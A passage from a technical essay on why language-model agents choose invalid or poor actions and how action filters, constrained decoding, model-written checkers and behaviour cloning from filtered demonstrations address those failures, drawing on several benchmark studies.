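Claude Opus 4.6 loses about five points when it has to work out for itself that it needs a tool or a partner, but about forty when it has to compare objects or when a task combines tools, capacity limits and coordination. Length explains little of this, since its successful runs averaged 9.4 steps on direct commands and 12.7 on compound collaboration. So leaving a condition out of the instruction does not by itself make a task much harder for a strong model, but some kinds of condition do.

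Wang and colleagues also gave some models a complete description of the environment, which removed the need to search. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate on tool use rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, so many of its earlier failures came from not finding the tool. But its success rate on implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. They think the extra facts obscured the one that mattered, the object's weight. Adding more state to the prompt may therefore improve performance on one kind of task while reducing it on another.

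Model size also matters. On direct commands, the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.6% with 3 billion parameters, 40.2% with 7 billion and 89.7% with 72 billion. All of them were trained to predict text, so that objective alone can't explain the smallest model's failure.

The fine-tuned column reports a behaviour-cloning experiment, in which the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20,346 instruction–action pairs from 1,942 runs by the 72-billion-parameter model. It learned direct commands well and tool use fairly well, but it hardly learned when to call for help. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to imitate the visible pattern of actions without learning to recognise when it should collaborate. The results fit that conclusion, though they come from one small student model and one set of demonstrations.

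### Actions mistaken for evidence

The demonstrator in that experiment had complete information about the environment. An expert who knows where the cloth is walks straight to it, and the recording shows the walk but not the expert's knowledge. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed how a model that learns from such recordings can draw false conclusions from its own actions. The paper's smallest example has two boxes.

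1. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances of either arrangement. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize.
2. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside. They omit what the expert knew.
3. A model trained on the recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are true of the expert.
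4. The model now has to act. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1, and this choice becomes part of its history.
5. The model predicts what it will find. In the recordings, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1, so it predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The model's prediction would be correct if the expert had opened the box, but it is wrong because the model guessed which box to open, and its guess carries no information about where the prize is.

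In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden arrangement, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that treats its own action like any other event in the recordings updates by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The correct update drops the middle factor, which describes how the expert's choice depends on the arrangement:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

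The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action as an intervention, which the agent imposed on the world rather than observed. The agent may still learn from what happens after the action, but not from having taken it.

This error can outweigh real feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with five levers, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitates knows which lever is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the agent pulls lever 3 and wins nothing, the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any one other lever, should fall to a third of what they were. But the agent also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the agent becomes more confident that lever 3 is the best even though it won nothing.

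The agent that made this mistake settled on a wrong lever in two of three simulated runs, each twenty rounds long. In one of those two runs, it pulled lever 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions explored more widely and was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of each run.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of its context, where it looks like something written by a person who knew the answer, so the model goes on to produce text that supports it. A household agent could similarly walk to a drawer on a guess, then act as if it had evidence that the knife was there.

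Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible when later observations reveal the hidden information, and large when they are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. For example, an agent that opens a drawer and finds it empty should then know that the object it wanted isn't there. In the MIRAGE-Bench case where an agent sent a password to the wrong person, the screen did show that the wrong conversation was open, so missing information can't fully explain that error.

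More expert recordings would not help. To correct the model, a trainer needs to show it what the expert would do after the model's own choice. Suppose that in one recording the prize is in box 1, but the model picks box 2. The trainer can't continue from a recording in which the expert opens box 2, because the expert opens box 2 only when the prize is there.

In recordings of the model's own attempts, by contrast, box 2 contains a frog half the time, so a model that trains on them learns that its choice doesn't guarantee what the box contains. Douglas and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the delusions can be removed by repeatedly retraining a model on its own attempts, which doesn't require an expert.

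They also identify a related fault in models that generate actions conditioned on success. In their example, an agent plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later cards, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a heart win more often, because most who start with a diamond play a heart later and lose. A model trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining cards perfectly. It chooses its first card as if a random player would finish the game. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own games in the same way raises the probability of starting with a diamond to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

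The logic of both arguments is sound, but they were tested on bandits and simple games. Those tests did not measure how many of the bad actions in a working language-model agent come from either fault.

### Repeating a move that just failed

When an agent's command fails, the software normally adds the command and an error message to the transcript and prompts the model again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the command. The experiments used eight small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

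The measure is the drop in log-probability of the failed move $a$ once the record of its failure joins the context $C$:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus \text{record}).$$

A positive $G$ means that the record works as intended. Gumaan first tested every model on the same fixed set of failing moves, most of them made by altering a correct move. On these, $G$ averaged −1.38 per token in natural-log units, so the record made each token of the failed move about four times as probable on average.

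Nearly all of this came from having the move in the transcript. Adding the move with a neutral reply, "Move received", raised its log-probability by 1.34 per token. Replacing the neutral reply with the error message changed it by another 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four of the eight models showed the effect clearly, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite.

The fixed set contained many moves that the models would never have chosen, and this turned out to matter. In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, Gumaan sorted the moves by how probable they were beforehand:

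| Probability before the attempt | Greedy decoding produces the move before the record | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

Real failures mostly belong in the second row, because an agent tries moves that it finds probable. The record helps with those, but the model still repeats the move more than a third of the time. When two of the models played whole games, the games rejected 81% of their moves, and 72% of the failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failure. Telling the models not to repeat failed moves made almost no difference. Blocking exact repeats nearly eliminated them, but 79% of moves were still illegal because the models switched to other illegal moves.

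Gumaan tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training, to find where the habit comes from. On the fixed set, the base model, trained only by pretraining, already had a $G$ of −0.52. General supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.10, a change that may be noise. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it by 0.30 and removed most of the effect. Across the five mechanisms, this is the most direct evidence that pretraining on text can itself produce a bad habit in an agent, but it comes from one family of checkpoints at one size.

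The habit seems to weaken in larger models. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, filled prompts with repetitions of one action and recorded what the model chose next. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 picked the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time. The strongest models in Chai and colleagues' Chinese chess games also recovered from most of their rejected moves.

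Repetition also undermines the assumption of independence behind the 40% figure. At an error rate of 3%, a 30-step run contains 0.9 mistakes on average. If mistakes always came in strings of eight, only about 11% of runs would contain any, leaving 89% without a mistake. An agent with a 3% error rate may therefore make occasional mistakes in most runs or get stuck repeating them in a few.

### The right information and the wrong action

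Some agents have the information they need, and even state it, but act against it. Schmied and colleagues studied this with a row of buttons that give noisy rewards with different averages. The agent gets 50 presses and has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models tried only 65% of them on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. The models showed what Schmied and colleagues call greediness: they settled early on whichever button had given the best rewards and rarely tried anything new after the first ten presses.

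The researchers also tested whether the models simply didn't know a better strategy. They asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out and follow UCB, a standard algorithm for the problem. UCB scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses, then presses the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in its written calculations 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button 21% of the time, but pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

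When the software pressed every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as UCB. The model could use information well enough once it had it, but it was poor at choosing actions mainly for the information they would provide.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure such a gap from inside a model. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step. The study covers 3,194 of its decisions.

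The measure needs two estimates. The first is a set of probabilities $\hat q(s)$ for what state the agent is in, which the researchers obtained by training classifiers on the model's internal activations. The second is a value $g(s)$ for each state, inferred from the moves that the model tended to make. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the belief-action gap for a chosen action $a_t$ is

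$$R_t = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big].$$

The gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action given its own estimated beliefs. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that it is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. Moving right leads to a state worth 1 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.8. Moving up leads to a state worth 0.2 from A and 0.7 from B, so its expected value is 0.3. An agent that moves up therefore has a gap of 0.5. An agent that moves right has no gap, even if it is actually in B, because the measure doesn't penalise mistaken beliefs.

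The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore made its actions more consistent with its estimated beliefs, but it did not make those beliefs more precise. On states not used in their training, the classifiers identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

I am cautious about the size of the measured gap because some of it must come from poor estimates of what the model values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

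The study's simpler checks are more persuasive. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it. They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model's answers to all six questions about the current state of the grid stayed correct.

The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. Okcu and colleagues paired the reasoning from one decision with the grid from another. On average, the model gave a probability of about 0.60–0.67 to the move that suited the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown. Adding one sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct switched the model's preference every time when its confidence was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time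 when its confidence was 0.95 or higher. An agent's next command depends heavily on text it has just written, which is why an unsupported guess is dangerous.

### Is next-token prediction itself at fault?

All of this might suggest that predicting text is simply the wrong training for an agent. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, give a reason to doubt it. They studied repeated decisions in which the agent chooses probabilities $\pi_t$ for its actions and then learns what every action would have cost, a list of losses $\ell_t$. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight:

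$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle \ell_t, \pi_t \rangle - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a).$$

An agent does well by this standard if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The theorem applies to training text in which each example gives several noisy descriptions of how good the options are, followed by the option that is truly best. In the paper's illustration, the text records how often someone clicked on each of three films and then names the person's favourite, taken from a survey. To predict the best option well, a model must estimate how likely each option is to be the best, given the noisy evidence. A model that samples from those probabilities will often choose options that look nearly as good as the best one, but rarely those that look much worse. If the noise is Gaussian and the model is flexible enough, this is equivalent to adding random noise to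 each option's total loss and choosing the option with the lowest result, a method already known to have low regret. The guarantee holds even when the losses later change in ways that the training text never showed.

GPT-4 behaved much like this on most of the sequences that Park and colleagues tried, and sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms. It failed on others, including one where the high loss always fell on whichever action GPT-4 favoured. A version of the theoretical model fitted to GPT-4's choices predicted them well where GPT-4 succeeded and badly where it failed. Park and colleagues caution that their assumptions may not hold for GPT-4's training data, and that real text may omit the best action or give the wrong one.

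The theorem still shows that the next-token objective can produce good decisions when the data pair situations with good actions. This is compatible with the argument about delusions because the two agents use different evidence, although in both cases the person who supplied the right action knew something that the model can't see. Park and colleagues' agent reads a list of losses from outside, whereas the deluded agent also reads its own earlier choices. Ortega and colleagues also show that sampling an action from the model's predictions is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but problems start on the next step if the model treats that sample as evidence.

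The training data explains more of these errors than the objective does. Ordinary text seldom pairs an exact situation with the exact command that a particular program accepts, and it often omits things the writer knew. The repeated-failure result is harder to attribute to either the data or the objective, because text does repeat itself, and a model that predicts text accurately should learn that.

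Current released models have also been trained as agents, so a failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on GroundAct can't be attributed to text prediction alone. The OLMo 2 base model better isolates the effect of text prediction, but at 1 billion parameters it is much smaller than the models people now typically deploy.

### Which causes demonstrations could remove

Cloning should work best at correcting how the model words its commands. Minimizing the loss directly raises the probability of the accepted string and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of alternatives such as "pick up the mug". The model can learn this without understanding the task. The gain may be largest where the command format is unusual and smallest where a good prompt already lists the commands.

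Agents can learn some hidden conditions from demonstrations more easily than others. An agent can learn to fetch a cloth before cleaning, because fetching is a visible step that recurs across many runs. It learns less when the demonstrator chose a step by making an unstated comparison, such as whether a table weighs more than one agent can lift. Writing that comparison into the demonstration might help, but Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

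More demonstrations by an expert with private information will not stop an agent from treating its own guesses as evidence. A demonstrator that sees only what the agent will see avoids the problem, because its choices don't depend on hidden knowledge. Such a demonstrator has to search, so its recordings will be longer and look less skilful. For a household agent, a recording in which someone opens four empty drawers before finding the knife may be better training than one in which they go straight to it. If the demonstrator does have private information, the correction has to come from the agent's own attempts, or from an expert who advises on the situations that those attempts produce.

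Clean demonstrations also do little to prevent repetition. If the demonstrator never issues a bad command, the recordings don't show what to do after a rejection. The small effect of supervised fine-tuning on OLMo 2 is consistent with this, although that stage used general instruction data rather than recordings of agents. Demonstrations that include a failure and a sensible recovery could teach more, provided the loss doesn't also train the model to reproduce the failed command.

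The gap between knowing and doing seems easier to close where a good demonstrator exists, since Schmied and colleagues' small model came close to UCB's results after learning to imitate its choices. For most work on websites or in offices, no algorithm is known to be near-optimal, and a model trained on demonstrators who rarely explore will rarely explore either.

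## When an action filter is enough and when training is needed

A builder can prevent many invalid actions without changing the model's weights. The software around the model can list the admissible actions in the prompt, block the model from writing anything else, or check each proposed command and ask again if it is invalid. These action filters don't need demonstrations, but some failures get past all of them because they constrain the command and not the reason for choosing it.

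### Listing the admissible actions

The list that helped an untrained model on ALFWorld also helped trained models. Three models that Che and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning failed to execute an action on 14–20% of steps with the list and on 50–65% without it. Some environments, such as ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, provide no list. The untrained model failed on 85.63% of steps in ScienceWorld.

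Extra information in the prompt can also lead models to take actions that the task doesn't need. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had models write calls to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and added the five most relevant entries from the service's documentation to the prompt. When models had to write the whole call, the documentation cut the number of invented endpoints (combinations of address and method that the service doesn't offer) by 82%. But many models then added optional parameters that the task didn't call for, apparently because the documentation mentioned them. When the prompt already contained the right endpoint, the documentation barely changed the share of correct calls.

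In ALFWorld, the list of valid actions also reveals part of the state. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only if the agent is at the cabinet and the bowl is there. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches the most likely places in a fixed order, reads only the list at each stop, and follows a fixed routine once the target appears. It solved all 134 test games in new rooms. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 91.8% of them normally and 74.6% with every observation blanked out.

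If the deployed system will supply a list of valid actions, the agent may as well use it. Otherwise, a success rate measured with the list is a poor predictor of the agent's performance in deployment.

### Blocking everything else

Constrained decoding acts on the model's token probabilities. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable command, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $h$ is the prompt plus any reasoning so far, an allowed token $w_i$ gets the probability

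$$p_C(w_i \mid h, w_{<i}) = \frac{p_\theta(w_i \mid h, w_{<i})}{Z_i},$$

where $Z_i$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that position.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to show when the method is safe. The probability of a complete correct answer $Y^*$ becomes

$$p_C(Y^* \mid h) = \frac{p_\theta(Y^* \mid h)}{\prod_i Z_i} \;\ge\; p_\theta(Y^* \mid h),$$

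because no $Z_i$ exceeds one. The constraint therefore can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that it permits that answer and that the prompt and reasoning stay the same. In tests on arithmetic, letter puzzles and competition mathematics, Nguyen and colleagues traced most of the apparent harm from constraints to comparisons in which the prompt or the output format had changed too. Rules that excluded invalid answers gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%.

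The proof's guarantee covers constraints on the answer but not on the reasoning. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all models played chess poorly when they had to give a move without reasoning first. An agent should normally reason freely, with the constraint applied only when it starts to write the command.

The guarantee also treats a wrong answer and a rejected one as equally bad, which is often untrue for an agent. In an invented case, the only admissible commands are "take mug 1" and "go to desk 2", and the model begins with "take" or "go" equally often. It finishes the admissible command 90% of the time after "take" but only 10% of the time after "go", because it usually continues "go" as "go ahead and take the mug".

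| Method | Takes the mug | Walks away | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, one attempt | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Constrained decoding | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sampling again until a command is admissible | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Constrained decoding makes the right command more likely, as the proof shows, but it also makes the wrong one ten times as likely. Once the model has written "go", the mask forces it to finish a command that it would otherwise have been unlikely to write. Resampling avoids this but takes two attempts on average. Another fix is to have the model choose from a numbered list. If each number is a single token, the mask applies only once and gives the same probabilities as resampling, 90% for the right command and 10% for the wrong one.

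Constrained decoding is most useful where the set of valid commands is too large to list but has a precise specification. Maninger and colleagues translated the formal specifications of web services into rules for the decoder. Without the rules, models invented 31% of endpoints on average, and when the prompt supplied the endpoint, 39% of calls contained invented parameters. The rules reduced both figures to zero, but many of the valid calls were still wrong. The share of correct calls rose from 13% to 28% when models wrote the whole call, and from 26% to 57% when they only filled in the parameters.

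The method also had drawbacks. Among models that could produce any runnable code, the share of whole calls that were runnable fell from 92% to 81%, possibly because the mask distorted the models' probabilities. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, although faster implementations exist. The method also needs access to the decoder, so Maninger and colleagues couldn't apply it to GPT-4o. Some hosted models accept a schema that limits the possible answers, which is enough for choosing from a numbered list.

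### Checking a proposal and asking again

Any model can be asked to try again after an invalid action, but this helps only if the model can correct its mistake. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moved at random. A model could request the list of legal moves and had three attempts at each step to give a valid action. Models not specifically trained for reasoning still lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Those models date from 2025, and the strongest models in the 2026 Chinese chess endgames recovered from most rejections.

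The retry message can itself cause problems. In Gumaan's experiments, including a failed move in the transcript made small models more likely to write some moves to which they had previously assigned low probability. A developer can leave the failed command out of the next prompt, which keeps the attempts independent, or include it with an explanation, which may help a stronger model.

An action filter also needs rules for which actions are valid. In a text game, the environment can serve as the checker because it can reject a bad command harmlessly. Where a bad command has consequences, someone has to write a check that runs before the command is executed.

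### AutoHarness: a model writes its own checker

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a language model write the checker. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model whose illegal moves had caused 78% of its losses in one public chess competition. They removed any list of available moves from the observations in 145 text games, so the model had to infer the rules from descriptions and feedback.

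1. Flash writes two Python functions. One proposes a move for a given board, and the other judges whether a move is legal.
2. The code plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops at the first illegal move or crash.
3. A "critic" collects up to five of the failed steps with their error messages, and Flash rewrites the code in response. If the checker approved an illegal move, Flash revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, Flash revises only the function that proposed it.
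4. Each version joins a tree of earlier versions, scored by its share of legal moves. The search chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling, which favours versions that have scored well but still tries less tested ones.
5. The search stops when every move is legal or time runs out. This took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.
6. During play, Flash proposes a move and the finished checker tests it. If the checker rejects the move, Flash gets another prompt with a warning that the action was illegal.

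On fresh test runs, the code made no illegal moves in any of the 145 games. However, the score in step 4 counts illegal moves but not legal moves that the checker wrongly blocks. A checker that permitted only a few safe moves could get a perfect score and still keep the player from playing well.

Lou and colleagues then tested the complete agent on 16 one-player games, running each game 20 times. Average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows six of the games.

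| Game | Legal moves, Flash (%) | Legal moves, Pro (%) | Legal moves, Flash with checker (%) | Reward, Flash | Reward, Flash with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7 | 88.1 | 96.6 | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Sokoban | 91.9 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
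| Bandit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 0.398 | 0.208 |

The checker missed a few illegal moves in live play, perhaps because Flash proposed moves unlike those the code had generated for its own tests.

Two games, Peg Jump and Rush Hour, account for about two-thirds of the net gain in reward. In Rush Hour, the filter was enough for Flash. In Fifteen Puzzle, it removed most of the illegal moves, but the agent still did badly. Flash already earned the full reward in six of the other games, so the filter could not improve its score there. Reward dropped in Bandit even though legality hardly changed, which suggests how much scores can vary over 20 runs.

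Lou and colleagues also had Flash write code that chose the moves, with no language model used during play. The code averaged 0.870, slightly above GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort at 0.844, and raised the Fifteen Puzzle score to 0.597. Where a program can play the game well, using it may be a better remedy for poor choices than training the model.

### Legal moves and lost games

In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested the limits of filtering in a strategy game. The game was written in November 2026, so no model could have seen it in training. Two players expand across an island of hexagonal tiles, capture villages, train units and attack each other's cities. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

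Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, each played a free version and a restricted version. In the free version, the model received the rules and the state and wrote an action. In the restricted version, it also received a numbered list of legal actions and could answer only with one of the numbers. An invalid action ended the turn.

The free agents' actions were invalid 98% of the time, and the agents won no games against a random player or a player that followed a short list of hand-written rules. Many of the invalid actions tried to train a unit in an occupied city, which the prompt explicitly prohibited. The restricted agents took no invalid actions and beat their free counterparts 41–5 and 38–10, with a few draws.

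But the restricted agents did worse than a player that chose at random from the same legal actions. Over 50 games each against the random player, Llama won 10% and lost 74%, while Ministral won 2% and lost 94%. Lucca had predicted in writing before the games that the restricted agents would beat the random player.

Llama and Ministral failed to beat the random player partly because they ended their turns too soon. Besides ending the turn, Llama took 0.9 actions per turn and Ministral 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player, so they left units idle and money unspent. This can't be the only reason, because a locally run Qwen model took 2.7 actions per turn and still didn't beat the random player.

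"End turn" was always the last option, so Lucca also ran two local models with the options shuffled. They still won only 18% and 22% of games against the random player. With shuffling, Qwen's record was clearly worse than random, but the local Llama's no longer was.

The result doesn't extend to all models that choose from a list. Two "decision models", built to assign probabilities to a set of options, beat the random player, and one won all 50 games. The study didn't include a frontier model, but it does show that valid actions aren't necessarily good ones, as the Chinese chess endgames also suggested. A filter can remove every invalid action and still leave an agent that chooses worse than at random.

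### Filters and training together

Training can improve the choice among legal actions, and a filter can remove any illegal ones that remain. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in chess. They took a small language model trained on online games and trained copies of it on the recorded moves of individual grandmasters, a form of behaviour cloning. They then combined the five best copies into one model that selects among them as it plays.

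Some versions had a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded legal moves, gave partial credit to illegal moves that resembled legal ones, and penalised malformed text. The reward did not depend on how good the move was. The table gives the combined model's score against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, as a percentage of the available points. A draw earned half a point, and one illegal move lost the game.

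| Training | No constraint | Constrained to legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning for legality | 69.1 | 78.7 |

The filter added 8.4 points to the model that had only supervised training. That training had already improved play, since every grandmaster copy outscored the original model without a filter. Reinforcement learning made illegal moves rarer for nine of the ten copies, but it also led to more draws and, in most cases, slightly fewer wins.

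Frisoni and colleagues call reinforcement learning and constrained decoding complementary because the combination scored highest. But it led by only 0.6 points, while individual copies' scores typically varied by three to five points between runs. The evidence is stronger for combining supervised training with a filter. If code can enforce legality, it is better to use training to teach the agent to choose well among legal actions.

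*ChessArena* gives an example of that. Qwen3-8B ranked almost last among the models tested. It was then trained with supervision on chess discussions and selected games, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from a chess engine. After this training, when given a list of legal moves, it was the best of the models without built-in reasoning. Some untrained models made illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when given the list, so moves still need to be checked.

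### Choosing a remedy

Three questions settle most cases.

1. **Can code check legality before the action takes effect?** If it can, add the check before collecting any demonstrations. If the environment rejects bad commands harmlessly, its own response will do. If neither is possible, the agent needs training, or a person has to approve risky actions.
2. **Is the action set closed?** For a short list, number the options and let the model choose one. For a large set with a formal specification, such as calls to a web service, constrain the decoder. If the action is free text, such as a message to a colleague, a filter can check its form but not whether it is true or suits the recipient. Lou and colleagues left out nine games for this reason, because their moves were open-ended dialogue.
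3. **Do failures remain once every action is legal?** Run the same tasks with the filter on, and compare the agent with a random choice among legal actions and with a few hand-written rules. If the agent now succeeds, as Flash did in Rush Hour, the filter is enough. If it still fails, it needs a better way of choosing: a stronger model, a program that plans, or training.

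## Building the base agent from demonstrations

For an agent that needs training, the first decision is whose actions the model should learn to reproduce.

### Choosing the demonstrator

People can demonstrate tasks that no program or model can do yet, but recording them is slow and expensive, and most existing records of human work show the result without the steps that led to it. A finished code change, for example, doesn't show which files the programmer opened first or which tests failed along the way. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) measured how much these missing steps matter in software work. They gave a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model 100 billion tokens of extra training, mostly on code repositories, proposed code changes and build logs, and then fine-tuned it as an agent. It fixed 60.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified,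 a set of real software problems, compared with 59.7% for a model that had only the fine-tuning. When recorded agent runs made up a small part of the extra data, the figure was 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

A hand-written program, like the one behind most ALFWorld demonstrations, always issues valid commands and takes almost no compute to run. But someone has to understand the task well enough to write it, and it may rely on facts that the agent can't see. Cloning the program makes sense only if the agent must also handle requests or rooms that the program can't, since otherwise the builder could deploy the program itself.

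A stronger model is now the usual demonstrator. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a 480-billion-parameter model to demonstrate coding tasks for an 80-billion-parameter one. A stronger model writes out its reasoning and can work from the same prompt as the student, so its choices need not depend on information the student lacks. But the recordings also include its mistakes and habits, and a small student may not be able to follow it. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs by two much larger ones. The smaller model often failed to improve on types of task it could not do at all before training.

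The model can also produce its own demonstrations. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the builder samples many attempts from the model and trains it on the successful ones. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) trains a command-line agent this way on 7,095 runs with verified outcomes. These demonstrations cover situations that the model reaches by its own actions, but only for tasks that it sometimes solves. With 16 attempts per task, a task that the model solves half the time yields eight demonstrations on average, while a task that it solves 2% of the time yields none in 72% of cases. Without a cap on runs per task, most of the training set will come from tasks that the model already does well.

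### Filtering runs and steps

The first filter selects runs by their outcome, and it works best with an objective checker. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) keeps a planning run only if a compiler and a validator confirm that it ended in a valid plan. The share of runs removed depends on their source. In one set of command-line runs collected for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter model, 15,748 of 22,309 passed the check.

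Because a successful run can still be a bad example, Singhal and colleagues also remove runs in which the agent found the answer in the repository's history or on the internet, or inspected the same files repeatedly.

Keeping only successful runs can also train the agent to treat guesses as knowledge. In Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, a model that opens a box at random finds the prize half the time. If the builder keeps only those runs, the opened box always contains the prize, just as in the expert's recordings, and any reasoning that treated the guess as knowledge enters the training set as a good example. For search tasks, a generous step limit helps because runs in which the agent opens several empty drawers first can still count as successes.

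Next come faults in single steps. The agent that put a book on the sofa succeeded despite trying to close a side table, and a builder could treat that step in several ways:

- Discard the whole run. This is simple, and it is what *ZGCM-1* does with web-research runs that contain invalid arguments or actions without matching observations. It also throws away the good steps.
- Cut out the command and the environment's reply. This works in ALFWorld because the command changed nothing. On a website, a misplaced click may have opened a menu, and the later observations would make no sense without it.
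- Leave the step in the history but exclude it from the loss. The model then learns the sensible command that followed the mistake without learning to make the mistake.

The last treatment is the most useful for teaching recovery, if the agent did recover. Runs that failed completely are harder to use, because many of their steps may be fine and nobody has marked which.

Shortening a demonstration can make it misleading. Caccia and colleagues had to trim long web pages to fit the student's context window, and sometimes this removed the button that the demonstrator clicked. They discarded those examples. Training on them would have taught the model to name buttons that weren't in its input, which is a hallucinated action.

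The demonstrator's reasoning is usually worth keeping. Caccia and colleagues trained models on three sets of runs in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in business software. The model trained on the set where every example included written reasoning did best, scoring nearly 15 percentage points above the untrained model and almost 5 above the next best trained model. But the reasoning needs to be checked against the prompt. If a demonstration includes "the knife is in drawer 3" before anyone has opened the drawer, cloning trains the model to make claims that the prompt doesn't support.

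### The loss and its mask

A recorded run is one long string of tokens, some written by the agent and some by the environment. The cloning loss should count only the agent's tokens. In the notation of *TrajLong* (2026), each token $x_i$ gets a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

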